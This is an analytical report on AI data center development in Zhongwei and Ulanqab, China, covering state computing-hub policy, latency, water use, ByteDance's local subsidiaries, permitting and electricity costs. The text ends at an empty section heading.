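Zhongwei lies on the edge of the Tengger Desert, about 1,000 km from Beijing, so it is much less convenient for engineers based in the capital. But it is close to China's geographical center, which gives it fairly good connections in every direction. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) also reports that it has a cool, dry climate, eight to ten months of natural cooling a year, and stable geology.

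The last of these claims needs some caution. The Haiyuan earthquake of 1920, one of the deadliest in history, struck Haiyuan County, which is now part of Zhongwei. The county is some distance from the main data center parks, and engineers can design buildings to withstand earthquakes, but a company choosing a site in Zhongwei would want its own survey.

Zhongwei already has ten large data center parks, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Meituan all have data operations there. ByteDance's new subsidiaries may therefore be there to expand its existing presence. The city's early data centers mostly stored data but are now adding AI computing, a change that a manager at China Unicom's local center describes in China Daily's *Zhongwei's computing power industry enters new stage* (2026). The article puts the electricity load of the city's cloud industry at 313.5 MW, double the level a year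 earlier.

Ulanqab probably has a much larger computing industry than Zhongwei, though official figures conflict. Ulanqab's industry is on course to use about 9 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2026, an average load of about 1 GW, which is more than three times Zhongwei's. But Zhongwei reports more computing capacity, with 283,100 petaflops to Ulanqab's 190,000, where one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. Electricity use is probably the better guide because the cities may be counting calculations at different levels of numerical precision, which can change the total several times over.

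### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Both cities have special status under Eastern Data, Western Computing, the state plan that steers data centers toward inland regions with more land and energy. In *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, chose eight regions as national computing hubs. Four have many users: the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and the Chengdu-Chongqing region. The other four, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, have renewable energy and a suitable climate. Within each hub, the plan concentrates large data centers in one or two clusters.

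The NDRC announced the clusters in the four energy-rich regions in December 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China plans four more data center mega clusters*. In February 2022, the NDRC and three other central departments completed the layout of eight hubs and ten clusters. An NDRC official quoted on the government website gov.cn explained that most data centers were in the east, where shortages of land and energy threatened their growth.

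Zhongwei is Ningxia's cluster. A regional plan for 2025 to 2027, summarized in Yinchuan's *银川市算力产业发展规划* (2025), designates Zhongwei and Yinchuan, the regional capital, as the two centers of the local industry. Inner Mongolia's cluster is named after Horinger, near the regional capital Hohhot, but also includes a data industry park in Jining, Ulanqab's central district.

ByteDance has a project in the Horinger part of the same cluster. China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024) describes a campus for ByteDance's cloud business, with four data center buildings and 100 MW of rack power in the first phase. The average of 25 MW per building is within the range ByteDance gave in June 2026 when it invited firms to test its self-built data centers, some of which may well be at Horinger.

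The regional government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024) sets out what Inner Mongolia offers investors. New data centers with 3,000 or more standard racks should in principle be built in the Horinger cluster, and projects elsewhere no longer qualify for support. Inside the cluster, the region promises cheap electricity, help with recruiting specialists, and 5 million yuan for a newly recognized research center. It also pays companies up to 2 million yuan a year for selling computing through its trading platform. These payments make little difference to a gigawatt campus whose buildings alone cost about 20 billion yuan.

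The region makes a more valuable offer to large AI computing centers, which will get quotas for new renewable energy once they are running. To qualify, a center needs at least 10 billion yuan of fixed investment and more than 10,000 petaflops. DeepSeek's reported campus would easily be big enough, but it might open too late. The policy took effect in June 2024 and lasts three years, so it expires about six months before DeepSeek's earliest reported target for having part of the site running. The region will probably renew the policy, but a company choosing a site now can't be sure of the terms.

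### Which computing can go far away

The NDRC's 2021 plan contains an early version of the usual rule that training goes to remote sites and inference stays near users. It called for the four energy-rich regions to prioritize work that doesn't have to happen in real time, such as offline analysis and backups. But it also set a 20-millisecond limit on one-way latency between any cluster's data centers and their users, and it listed AI inference among the uses that clusters should support. Only data centers inside cities had to meet a stricter limit of 10 milliseconds, for uses such as high-frequency trading, virtual reality and connected vehicles.

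The delay to Ulanqab is much shorter than either limit, at least for users in Beijing. Light travels through fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. Ulanqab is about 350 km from Beijing, so the 700 km round trip takes at least 3.5 milliseconds. Beijing Review reports an actual delay of 4.2 milliseconds, which is believable because cables don't run perfectly straight and the equipment along the way adds a little delay. Some articles put the distance at only 240 km, which would lower the minimum to 2.4 milliseconds.

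A language model takes far longer than that to answer. It writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time. If it needs half a second to start and then produces 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 10.5 seconds. The round trip to Ulanqab adds 4.2 milliseconds, or 0.04%. This delay occurs only once per answer because the model keeps sending tokens without waiting for the user to acknowledge each one. A user in Shenzhen, about 2,000 km from Ulanqab, would wait at least 20 milliseconds for the round trip and perhaps twice that on a real network, which would also be too short to notice.

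Delays can add up when an AI agent goes back and forth between the model and other computers. If the agent consulted a database in Beijing 200 times in a row, the distance would add 0.84 seconds, which is negligible for a task that takes several minutes.

Some work does need a nearby site. A virtual reality headset has to respond to each head movement almost at once, and factory machines and vehicles may need to react just as fast. Traders who compete to be first put their computers next to the exchange because even one millisecond matters. An Alibaba Cloud executive has called Ulanqab's cable a game-changer for quantitative trading and online gaming. That is plausible for games and for research on trading strategies, but not for the fastest trading.

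ByteDance probably has more work that needs very fast responses than DeepSeek does. When someone swipes to the next video, its systems have a fraction of a second to choose one, and they may have to look up data several times. Those systems should stay close to their data and, if possible, to users. But ByteDance's chatbots and video generators could run almost anywhere in China.

A company can't easily split a training run between Beijing and Ulanqab, because the chips constantly exchange results. A remote site therefore suits training only if it can hold the whole run. A big campus can, which helps explain why remote regions attracted training first.

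TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that DeepSeek nevertheless intends to use the planned Huawei chips at its remote campus for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. Inference makes sense even at a site in the grasslands, contrary to the usual rule, because the distance adds so little delay. Xinhua reports that Zhongwei's data centers already handle both training and inference for 13 large models. The Huawei chips would fill only part of DeepSeek's site, so the company could still train models there on other hardware.

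### Water

Water is a more serious constraint than distance. Ulanqab has 484 cubic meters of water per person, less than a quarter of the national average. It gets under 400 mm of rain a year, while its sun and wind can evaporate about 2,000 mm. A drought in June 2023 left hundreds of thousands of farm animals short of drinking water and nearly 10,000 people temporarily without it. One of its counties, Shangdu, has sealed 2,008 wells since 2020 to reduce pumping by about 20 million cubic meters a year. 着陆TouchBase contrasts these figures with the city's enthusiasm for data centers.

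A data center can save electricity by using more water. Evaporative cooling sprays water onto pipes or into the air, and the water carries heat away as it evaporates. Dry cooling takes more power because it relies on fans, and on compressors in warm weather. Alibaba reports using 0.205 liters of water per kilowatt-hour in air-cooled data centers and 1.799 liters with evaporative cooling, almost nine times as much. For 1 GW of servers running continuously, the difference is about 14 million cubic meters of water a year.

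The price of water may do little to discourage evaporative cooling. If it reduced the PUE of a 1 GW site from 1.25 to 1.15, it would save 100 MW, worth about 307 million yuan a year at the 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour that Ulanqab's data centers can get. At Alibaba's rate of water use, water would have to cost about 22 yuan per cubic meter before dry cooling became cheaper, and Chinese industry usually pays much less than that. Ulanqab's cold climate reduces both the saving and the water use, but operators would still have an incentive to use water unless the rules prevent it.

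Ulanqab bars data centers from using groundwater for cooling, according to the city's water bureau. Li Yi, VNET's technical director in the city, said that all of the company's cooling water is treated wastewater and that its cooling does not affect natural water sources or groundwater. VNET cools with outside air for nearly ten months of the year and turns on its water sprays only on the hottest summer days. Other operators have installed closed cooling towers or systems that need no water.

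The city's water and electricity totals support the claim that the industry has used water sparingly so far. In 2025 its data companies used 1.54 million cubic meters of water and 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, according to *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*. That is about 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour, much closer to Alibaba's figure for air cooling than to its figure for evaporative cooling.

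But the industry is growing fast. If the 6.6 GW of projects that Ulanqab had approved by mid-November all ran at full load and used water at the 2025 rate, they would need about 21 million cubic meters a year, roughly what Shangdu saved by sealing its wells. Newer buildings may use less, and few data centers run at full load all the time. Still, it is not clear where that much reclaimed water would come from. If each resident produced 100 liters of wastewater a day, it would take the wastewater of more than half a million people, about a third of Ulanqab's population, and many residents live far from the data centers. Cities also use reclaimed water for parks and other industries, which would then need another supply.

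Zhongwei is building its water supply in advance. In a January 2026 letter, the local environment bureau approved a plant that can treat 30,000 cubic meters a day for companies in one part of the data center cluster, with a separate reclaimed water plant alongside it. At full capacity, the main plant would supply 11 million cubic meters a year, seven times what Ulanqab's whole industry used in 2025. That could support about 3.5 GW of data centers at Ulanqab's rate of use, or only 0.7 GW with evaporative cooling at Alibaba's rate. Both capacity figures would be lower in practice because some of the water is for drinking and washing.

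Concern about water has continued. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA visited Ulanqab and reported in November, in *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026), that the boom was raising questions about the sustainability of water use in a drought-prone region. VNET's statement to Xinhua the month before about reclaimed water is the most direct reply from an operator, but it covers only one company and outsiders can't easily check it. Tencent publishes a single figure for its total water use, with no breakdown for dry regions, and Huawei, the first big company to set up in Ulanqab, publishes no standard environmental report.

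着陆TouchBase goes further and describes herders who have to dig ever deeper wells, though it doesn't name them or link their wells to a particular data center. Its stronger point is that Chinese law puts household needs first and requires planners in dry regions to consider the environment, but a gigawatt campus brings in far more investment and tax than a few thousand herding families. The article recommends basing approvals on the driest years on record instead of average ones. That seems sensible, since a campus will run for decades and the worst shortages will come when herders need water most.

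### Jobs and farmland

Construction has brought a lot of money into the area around Ulanqab's main development zone, where nearly 30,000 people were working on 22 projects in October 2026. A couple who run a diner in a nearby village told Beijing Review that their takings had risen from 500 yuan on a good day to more than 2,000. The surrounding township had four places to eat before 2023 and now has 35. Rents have also risen, and a 20-square-meter room costs 1,600 yuan a month. Beijing Review is state media, which tends to pick success stories, but so many building sites would be expected to increase demand for food and lodging. Many of the builders come from other parts of China, and much of their spending will stop when they leave.

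Permanent jobs are fewer and need more training. Xinhua interviewed a 23-year-old from Ulanqab who worked as a hotel waiter in Qingdao, came home for a training course, and now inspects power, cooling and server equipment at a data center. A training base in Inner Mongolia that pairs vocational courses with data centers has taught more than 2,000 people. The computing industry's revenue in Ulanqab grew by only 12% in the first half of 2026, while its electricity use grew by 90%. New halls that have yet to earn much may explain part of the gap, but the gap also suggests that most of the value goes to the companies using the computing. Inner Mongolia is also trying to attract AI businesses so that it does more than host data centers.

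*From potato farms to data centres* (Lee, 2026), published by CNA, reports that data centers are replacing farms and grazing land, and that there is concern about the effect on livelihoods. The land lost is a small part of Ulanqab, which grows about 4.5 million tons of potatoes a year, 6% of China's total. The loss falls mainly on households close to the development zone. Some can rent out rooms or find work at the new sites, but these options may not help a herder who loses pasture.

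## Setting up a company, getting land and obtaining permits

Chinese technology companies usually register a subsidiary in a new city before buying land there. ByteDance registered two in Zhongwei in July 2026, but some coverage got the details wrong. *'데이터센터 확장' 노리는 中 빅테크, 기대·우려 시선 공존* (박정민, 2026), an article for the Korean news site iNews24, reported that ByteDance had set up subsidiaries in Ulanqab and Zhongwei on 21 July, with capital in the range of 200 million yuan. The Chinese Yicai article on which the Korean one was based puts both companies in Zhongwei, with capital of 220 million and 240 million yuan. 马 also mentions a new ByteDance company in Ulanqab, but doesn't give its name, its capital or a date more specific than the year.

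Registry data corrects the Chinese article too. 证券时报's *抖音在宁夏中卫成立两家新公司* (2026), a Securities Times report based on the company database Qichacha, lists the two companies as Zhongwei Saishang Mingsha Technology, with capital of 2.2 billion yuan, and Zhongwei Shuofang Xinghe Technology, with 2.4 billion. 中华网's *字节跳动在中卫成立新科技公司 注册资本22亿* (2026), which uses a rival database, gives the same figure for the first company, and ITBear's *字节跳动全资控股新公司中卫朔方星河科技成立，注册资本达24亿* (2026) gives the same figure for the second. Yicai probably misplaced a decimal point, since 2.2 billion is 22亿 in Chinese and 220 million is 2.2亿.

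Both subsidiaries are directly owned by Beijing Zitiao Network Technology, not by the similarly named ByteDance company in Yicai's article. Douyin Group (Hong Kong), one of ByteDance's holding companies, is above it in the ownership chain. Tian Kai is the legal representative of both subsidiaries.

### What the business scope means

Every Chinese company registers a business scope, a list of the activities it may carry out. The company chooses the list and can change it later. Some activities also need a license, but leasing non-residential property does not. Under China's Civil Code, a contract isn't void merely because it falls outside the scope. A company can also list an activity and never do it, so the leasing entry means only that ByteDance wanted the option of renting out buildings, which could be data centers, offices, warehouses or shops. Leasing is just one entry on the list, alongside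 IT consulting, software development and systems integration.

ByteDance has used much the same list elsewhere. *字节跳动在北京成立云瑞长石科技公司* (东方财富网, 2026) describes a company in Beijing whose scope includes leasing, and *抖音在乌鲁木齐投资成立科技新公司* (东方财富网, 2026) describes one in Urumqi, in the far west. *抖音成立汇智观云科技公司* (钟钧渤, 2026) describes a new company in Shanghai, and *字节跳动在昆明成立新公司 注册资本7亿* (第一财经, 2026) reports another in a zone on the Laos border that Kunming administers.

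| Company | Place | Reported in 2026 | Registered capital (yuan) | Property leasing in the reported scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yunrui Changshi | Beijing | June | 1.6 billion | Yes |
| Saishang Mingsha | Zhongwei | July | 2.2 billion | Yes |
| Shuofang Xinghe | Zhongwei | July | 2.4 billion | Yes |
| Beiye Shuqing | Kunming's border zone | August | 700 million | Not mentioned |
| Huizhi Guanyun | Shanghai | August | 1.56 billion | Yes, with property management |
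| Lubei Chengyun | Urumqi | November | Not reported | Yes |

News summaries of these lists are selective. 中华网 leaves leasing out of its summary for Saishang Mingsha, so the absence of leasing from the Kunming report is weak evidence that the full list omits it.

In Beijing and Shanghai, offices are at least as likely as data centers. 钟钧渤 notes that regional headquarters often combine technology and property in this way and may hold office parks as well as data centers. Chinese internet companies have also been buying more of the property they use. *Tech firms spending big on strategic land buys* (Cheng, 2026) reports that they committed more than 15 billion yuan to land in major cities between late 2025 and May 2026.

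Office space is a poor explanation for Zhongwei, because no one needs 4.6 billion yuan of it in a city of about a million people. But the companies might not be building anything. They could buy finished halls, or they could rent halls, as ByteDance does almost everywhere else, and spend their capital on servers. Subletting the rented halls to other ByteDance companies would also count as property leasing.

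In early December ByteDance set up a third company, Zhongwei Volcano Engine Technology, according to ITBear's *中卫火山引擎科技公司成立 由抖音间接全资持股* (2026). It is named after Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. This makes it more likely that the other two companies were also set up for computing, though a cloud business also needs local sales and support staff.

### Why use a separate company

ByteDance could own a data center through its existing Beijing company, but one reason to set up a local company is to get land. Local governments prefer companies registered in their area because they receive more of those companies' taxes, and they often make local registration a condition of an investment agreement.

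A separate company also makes the data center easier to sell. Under China's Urban Real Estate Administration Law, a buyer of land for construction generally can't resell the land until making at least 25% of the planned investment. Selling the company that holds the land avoids much of this restriction, and the permits stay with the company. If ByteDance plans two sites or two phases in Zhongwei, it could later sell just one, which would explain why it registered two nearly identical companies there.

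The local company can borrow against its own land, building and rent. This matters less to ByteDance than to a smaller company, because the group can borrow cheaply in its own name, as it did with the $29.6 billion loan that Dina describes. ByteDance may also be separating buildings from equipment. In July it set up an equipment-leasing company, according to 证券时报's *字节跳动投资成立设备租赁公司* (2026). Separating the two would help with borrowing, since lenders prefer buildings to servers as security.

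Limited liability is another advantage, because a shareholder normally loses only the capital it has promised if a project fails. This protection is weaker for the two Zhongwei companies, which each have a single shareholder. China's Company Law makes a sole shareholder liable for the company's debts unless it can prove that it kept its own assets separate from the company's. Banks may also ask the parent for a guarantee.

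The tax benefits are uncertain. Property tax on a leased building is 12% of the rent. On a building that the owner uses itself, it is 1.2% of the original cost, after a deduction of 10% to 30%. If a building cost 1 billion yuan and could be leased to an affiliate for 100 million a year, the owner would pay 12 million yuan a year in property tax by leasing it, compared with 8.4 to 10.8 million by using it itself. Companies in western China can pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25% until the end of 2030 if at least 60% of their revenue comes from industries the state encourages, but rent from a sister company may not qualify.

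The rules on foreign ownership may be a better explanation. In China, selling data center space to outside customers is a telecom business that requires a license. The company in Kunming's border zone has the same direct owner as the two in Zhongwei and is registered as a subsidiary of a foreign-invested enterprise. The Zhongwei companies presumably have the same status because of their Hong Kong parent. China has generally kept wholly foreign-owned companies out of this business, apart from a pilot program that began in 2024 in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan. Unless the program has since reached Ningxia, the two Zhongwei companies would have difficulty selling space to the public. They could still own buildings and lease them to a licensed ByteDance affiliate, which would fit the leasing entry in their registrations.

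### From registration to construction

Registration takes days and commits a company to very little. The steps that follow take longer, though some can run in parallel:

1. Land. The state owns urban land, so the company buys a right to use it, which lasts up to 50 years for industrial land. The local government has to offer industrial land through a public tender, auction or listing. It must announce the sale at least 20 days in advance, and a listing stays open for at least 10 more.
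2. Project filing. Under a State Council regulation in force since 2017, the investor reports the project's location, size, content and total cost through a government website before starting work. For most private projects this is a notification, and officials don't have to approve it.
3. Energy review. This is a real approval, and a company can't start construction without it. The current rules, which the NDRC put into force in September 2025, also cover carbon emissions. The usual threshold is 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of only 0.57 MW, so practically every large data center needs a review.
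4. Environmental approval. Officials look at matters such as noise, waste and the exhaust from backup generators. A 110-kilovolt substation, like the one in China Unicom's Ulanqab project, needs at least a short environmental report.
5. Planning and construction permits. The planning authority checks the use of the land and the design of the buildings. The housing and construction authority then issues the permit that allows work to begin.
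6. Grid connection. The company applies to the grid operator, which decides how and when the site can get its power.
7. Telecom license. A company needs one if it will sell space or computing to outsiders, but not to house its own group's servers.

The project filing would be the best evidence of what ByteDance is doing in Zhongwei, because it has to describe the project. A land record might not be enough, since "industrial land" can mean a data center or a factory, although land records can be more specific. In February 2026, a ByteDance subsidiary won two plots in Beijing's Haidian district at auction, and the city's planning commission published the result. *TikTok Owner ByteDance Buys USD403.4 Million Land in Beijing* (Sun, 2026) reported that the plots were for office buildings. If ByteDance is taking over finished halls in Zhongwei, there should be a property transfer or a lease, and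 no construction permit for new buildings.

Buying land would be a much stronger commitment than registering a company. If a buyer hasn't started building within a year of the agreed date, the local government can charge up to 20% of the land price. After two years, the government can take the land back without compensation. These penalties discourage companies from collecting sites they may never use, but the charge is small where land is cheap. ByteDance paid 2.8 billion yuan for 39,522 square meters in Haidian, or about 71,000 yuan per square meter, while industrial land in western China often costs a few hundred yuan per square meter. At 300 yuan per square meter, a 20-hectare site would cost 60 million yuan, little more than 1% of the cost of a large data center excluding servers.

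The energy review is therefore a bigger obstacle than the price of land, especially now that the largest projects need national approval. Local government support in Zhongwei or Ulanqab isn't enough for a gigawatt campus to start construction.

DeepSeek appears to be at an earlier stage. None of the main reports on its Ulanqab plan mentions a local subsidiary, a plot of land or a project filing. Chinese news sites reported ByteDance's Zhongwei companies within three days of their registration, so they would probably have reported a company registered in DeepSeek's own name, but they might have missed one registered in a partner's or landlord's name.

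### The Datong project

ByteDance has been through this process before. Its computing center near Datong, in northern Shanxi province, is the second phase of the Volcano Cloud Taihang project. The provincial government first released a detailed plan in July 2024, and by early 2025 it had posted a document on its website confirming the approval. ByteDance controls the project company, Volcano Cloud (Datong) Technology, a local company named after its cloud business. The new Volcano Engine company in Zhongwei could have a similar role.

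Chen reported that the approved project covers 205,013 square meters and has six two-story data center buildings, one six-story building for other functions, 15,604 server cabinets of 12 kW each and 510 network cabinets. The server cabinets could draw at most 15,604 × 12 kW, or about 187 MW, though operators rarely run every cabinet at its limit. Data Center Dynamics' *ByteDance to develop 614m AI data center in Shanxi province China* places the site in a big data park in Guangling County, but lists 12,604 server cabinets, or about 151 MW. It cites Chen's newspaper as its source, so the lower figure is probably a typing error.

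The planned investment of 4.5 billion yuan ($614 million) is about 24 million yuan per megawatt, within the range of 20 to 25 million for recent Chinese data centers without AI servers. If the site had only 12,604 cabinets, the figure would be almost 30 million, which is another reason to prefer the higher cabinet count. Filling 187 MW with AI servers would cost about 45 billion yuan at Epoch AI's rate, ten times the announced investment.

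The design is also modest by 2026 standards. One server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kW, so a 12 kW cabinet can power only one. The newest AI systems draw more than 100 kW per cabinet and would need different power and cooling equipment.

It is unclear how much of the second phase ByteDance has built. At the usual Chinese pace of construction, the halls could have been ready by early 2026 if work began soon after the approval. They would average about 31 MW each, the right size for the testing that ByteDance sought firms to do in June 2026, so Datong is a good candidate for the site of that testing. The approval gave ByteDance permission for a large data center of its own well before the Zhongwei registrations.

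### What the registered capital could pay for

By Yicai's figures, the two Zhongwei companies would have 460 million yuan between them, a tenth of the correct total of 4.6 billion. At Datong's cost per megawatt, 460 million yuan would pay for about 19 MW, less than one of Datong's six halls. The correct total would pay for about 191 MW, as much as the whole Datong project.

But registered capital is the amount that shareholders have promised to put in, not a budget or cash in the bank, and the Company Law gives them five years to pay it. Beijing Zitiao therefore has until July 2031 to provide the 4.6 billion yuan, and could reduce the amount before then if it follows the rules that protect creditors. If a subsidiary can't pay its debts, though, its creditors can demand the unpaid capital early.

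The companies could also spend far more than their capital by borrowing. China generally requires investors to cover at least 20% of a project's cost themselves, so 4.6 billion yuan of capital could support projects worth 23 billion. That would pay for almost 1 GW of buildings and power equipment at Datong's cost per GW. If ByteDance instead spent the 4.6 billion on AI servers for rented halls, the servers would fill only about 19 MW of capacity.

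The registrations don't show which of these it intends. Building 191 MW would add only about 4% to the nearly 5 GW it already occupies in China. Even if it built a full gigawatt in Zhongwei, it would still rent most of its space.

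## Securing electricity

A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). That is close to what Ulanqab's whole computing industry is on course to use in 2026, and about 4% of the electricity Shanghai used in 2025, according to the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）* (2026). In China, a company planning a site this large has to arrange separately for a connection that can deliver the power and a contract with a power producer. The connection is usually harder to get.

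### How power reaches a large site

Inner Mongolia Power, a regional company separate from the much larger State Grid, handles grid connections in Ulanqab. Its engineers check whether nearby lines and substations can carry the new load, then decide where the site should connect and at what voltage. If not, the company has to strengthen its network before the customer can use its own substation. China Unicom's project in the city has one 110-kilovolt substation for 80 MW of IT power. A gigawatt campus would need more than ten of that size, or fewer at 220 kilovolts.

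Approvals and design cause more delay than equipment. An executive at Shanghai Electric's transmission business told Huanqiu (2026) that a transformer takes 4 to 6 months to arrive in China and 18 to 24 in North America. Yang Kun, who works on data center products at Envision's battery company, told 第一财经 for *智算中心上演交付竞赛，算电协同迎来双向基建大考* (2026) that a conventional power connection takes 12 to 24 months, while the data center takes 6 to 9 once its design is final. Yang sells power systems and has a reason to stress the gap, but *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026) relays a similar estimate from the Shanghai Securities News that a substation takes about 18 months to get approval and a hall takes four or five months to build.

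Large electricity users in China increasingly buy their power on a market. They sign contracts with generators or retailers, often for a year, and pay the grid company separately to deliver it. Officials push them to do this. Under the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *2026年上海市电力直接交易年度工作方案* (2025), a company that has traded on the market and goes back to buying through the grid company without good reason pays 1.5 times the grid company's price.

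A buyer that wants renewable power can sign a contract with a wind or solar farm, or buy green certificates, each representing 1,000 kWh of renewable generation. Certificates can come with the electricity or separately. A data center that buys them separately can run on whatever mix of power the local grid is supplying, including coal, and still report renewable consumption.

The third option is a direct connection, in which a wind or solar farm supplies a customer over a dedicated line. Shanghai's *上海市绿电直连有序发展工作方案* (2026) lists the three national notices that govern these projects: general rules and a pricing notice from 2025, and a 2026 notice on lines shared by several users. The general rules require a project to use at least 60% of its available generation itself and to meet at least 30% of the customer's demand, rising to 35% by 2030. According to Huayuan Securities' *算电协同* (2026),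 the first two notices settled which kinds of project qualify and what fees they pay. The fee for using the public grid depends mainly on the size of the connection, so an operator with its own wind farm still pays to keep the grid available as a backup.

The central government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 supports direct connections for data centers, Pan and Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters. An April action plan also proposes exploring nuclear power and hydrogen for computing sites, according to GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026).

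### Renewable shares and efficiency

New data centers in the national computing hubs are supposed to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. This applies to new projects in Zhongwei and in the part of Ulanqab that belongs to the Horinger cluster. The credit rating agency Dagong Credit (2026) notes that the official wording has changed from "strive for" to "ensure". A 2025 policy on green certificates, *关于促进可再生能源绿色电力证书市场高质量发展的意见*, calls for the share to rise further above 80% by 2030.

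Enforcement has been slower. The NDRC's *关于2025年可再生能源电力消纳责任权重及有关事项的通知* (2025) told provinces to count the share by certificates, but only to monitor new hub data centers that year, not to assess them. New measures took effect on 1 August 2026. According to China Policy's *new measures extend renewable consumption targets beyond electricity* (2026), they place duties on provinces and energy-intensive industries. Officials said they had included computing because its electricity demand was growing so fast (GMT8 Press, 2026). It is less clear what happens to an individual operator that misses the target.

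Buying certificates is a fairly cheap way to meet the target on paper. A 1 GW site would need about 7 million of them a year to cover 80% of its consumption. At an assumed price of 10 yuan each, they would cost 70 million yuan, or around 2% of the electricity bill in Ulanqab.

Zhongwei has gone beyond certificates by supplying its data centers directly from a 500 MW solar plant since May 2026, according to Huanqiu's *算电协同成为业界关注热词* (2026). Solar plants in the region average about a sixth of their maximum output, so this one would average about 83 MW, a little over a quarter of the 313.5 MW load that China Daily reported for the city's cloud industry. The main park's renewable share was above 65% in 2025, before the plant opened. That is below the 80% required of new data centers, but the park includes older ones that the rule doesn't cover.

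A 2024 action plan by the NDRC and three other agencies capped power usage effectiveness (PUE) at 1.2 for data center projects in the national hubs and 1.25 for other large new data centers. Ulanqab's cold air makes 1.2 relatively easy to reach. The same limit applies to hubs near the eastern cities, so a new data center there can't be much less efficient than one in Inner Mongolia.

### The bill for one gigawatt

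Data centers in Ulanqab pay about 0.35 yuan per kWh, while industrial users in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen pay about 0.7, according to People's Daily Online. A very large buyer might pay slightly less in Ulanqab, so the table also includes a price of 0.33. The second row assumes a more realistic average load of 70%.

| Average load of a 1 GW site | Electricity used (billion kWh) | Ulanqab at 0.33 yuan (billion yuan) | Ulanqab at 0.35 yuan (billion yuan) | Large eastern city at 0.70 yuan (billion yuan) | Saving in Ulanqab (billion yuan) |
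|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.76 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 3.1 to 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.13 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.1 to 2.3 |

An Alibaba Cloud executive has claimed that putting a data center in Ulanqab can save 5 billion yuan a year. To save that much at these prices, the site would have to draw 1.5 to 1.6 GW around the clock, or have a capacity of 2.2 to 2.3 GW and run at 70% load. No data center that large is running in the city. At its 2026 electricity use, Ulanqab's entire computing industry saves only about 3.2 billion yuan a year compared with eastern prices.

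For a 1 GW site at full load, the price gap would have to be 0.57 yuan per kWh, putting the eastern price at about 0.9 yuan. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) implies a gap that wide, citing a Beijing news site's report that data centers in Hohhot pay a third of the Beijing price. If Ulanqab's 0.35 yuan were also a third, Beijing's price would be 1.05 yuan, and a gigawatt at full load would save about 6 billion yuan. But 1.05 yuan is well above the usual industrial rate, so the comparison may involve peak prices in Beijing or an unusually cheap direct supply in Hohhot.

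The executive's claim is also closer to correct if it refers to 1 GW of IT power and compares Ulanqab with an inefficient eastern data center. With a PUE of 1.2 in Ulanqab and about 1.4 in the east, the saving at full load would be nearly 5 billion yuan. Compared with a new eastern site with a PUE of 1.25, it would be 4 billion. The executive's number is possible for a future campus under favorable assumptions, but too high for a typical gigawatt of capacity.

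Even a saving of 3 billion yuan a year is small next to the cost of the chips. A gigawatt of AI servers loses about 4 billion yuan in value every month, so waiting one extra month for a grid connection would cost more than a year's saving on electricity. Dagong Credit's figure that electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data center's operating costs can only be true for a landlord, who doesn't pay for the servers.

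### Envision's campus

The main example of direct renewable supply in Ulanqab is Envision's Galaxy campus, which opened on 6 August 2026. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes a visit to the site by SemiAnalysis in September. Envision, a Chinese maker of wind turbines and batteries, builds its own wind farms and a dedicated line to the campus, and it made the batteries that smooth the load. It also helped design the substation, which arrives partly assembled. Two internet companies have taken all four phases, which Envision is building to their requirements. Tan and colleagues don't name them, though ByteDance is an obvious candidate given how much space it rents.

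Reports give very different sizes for the campus:

- 120 MW is the first phase, which Envision delivered in August, within a year of starting.
- 800 MW is the maximum IT power Envision plans for all four phases by the end of 2027.
- 2 GW is the "planned total capacity" that Envision gave Global Times. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026) also treats it as the eventual size of the data center.
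- 3 GW is the total for all of Envision's planned data centers in Inner Mongolia, according to Tan and colleagues.

*Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China* (Lu, 2026) quotes an Envision spokesperson as saying that 2 GW of renewable energy capacity backs the site. This suggests that the 2 GW figure describes the power plants and that other outlets applied it to the data center. The arithmetic is consistent with this reading. At a PUE of 1.2, 800 MW of IT power needs 960 MW in total. Wind farms in a good location produce perhaps 35% to 40% of their maximum output over a year, so 2 GW of wind would average 700 to 800 MW, or 73% to 83% of what the full campus needs. A company aiming for an 80% renewable share would build about that much. It is still possible that Envision plans to add more halls later.

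The opening announcements also mixed current and planned capacity. Envision said that the campus supports a million AI chips, but this can only describe the finished campus. Sharing 120 MW among a million chips would give each one 120 watts, far too little for a modern accelerator.

Envision's figure for renewable supply has the same problem. Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) reported that directly connected renewable power exceeded 80%. A day later, the general manager of Envision's data center business told Lu that the company "plans to develop" direct supply there. In November, EconoTimes' *Envision Activates 800 V DC System for AI Workloads in China* (2026) listed the renewable share among Envision's targets and cited a Caixin report that workers were still finishing and testing the first phase. Envision hasn't published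 a measured share for a full year of operation.

A high share will also be harder to reach than it looks from the annual totals. On a windy night the farms could produce almost 2 GW, twice what the full campus can use, and Envision would have to store, sell or waste the surplus. The campus would need nearly all its power from somewhere else on a calm night. To cover 80% of demand hour by hour through direct supply, Envision needs more wind farms or a lot of storage. Solar farms would help because they produce at different times.

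### When the wind drops

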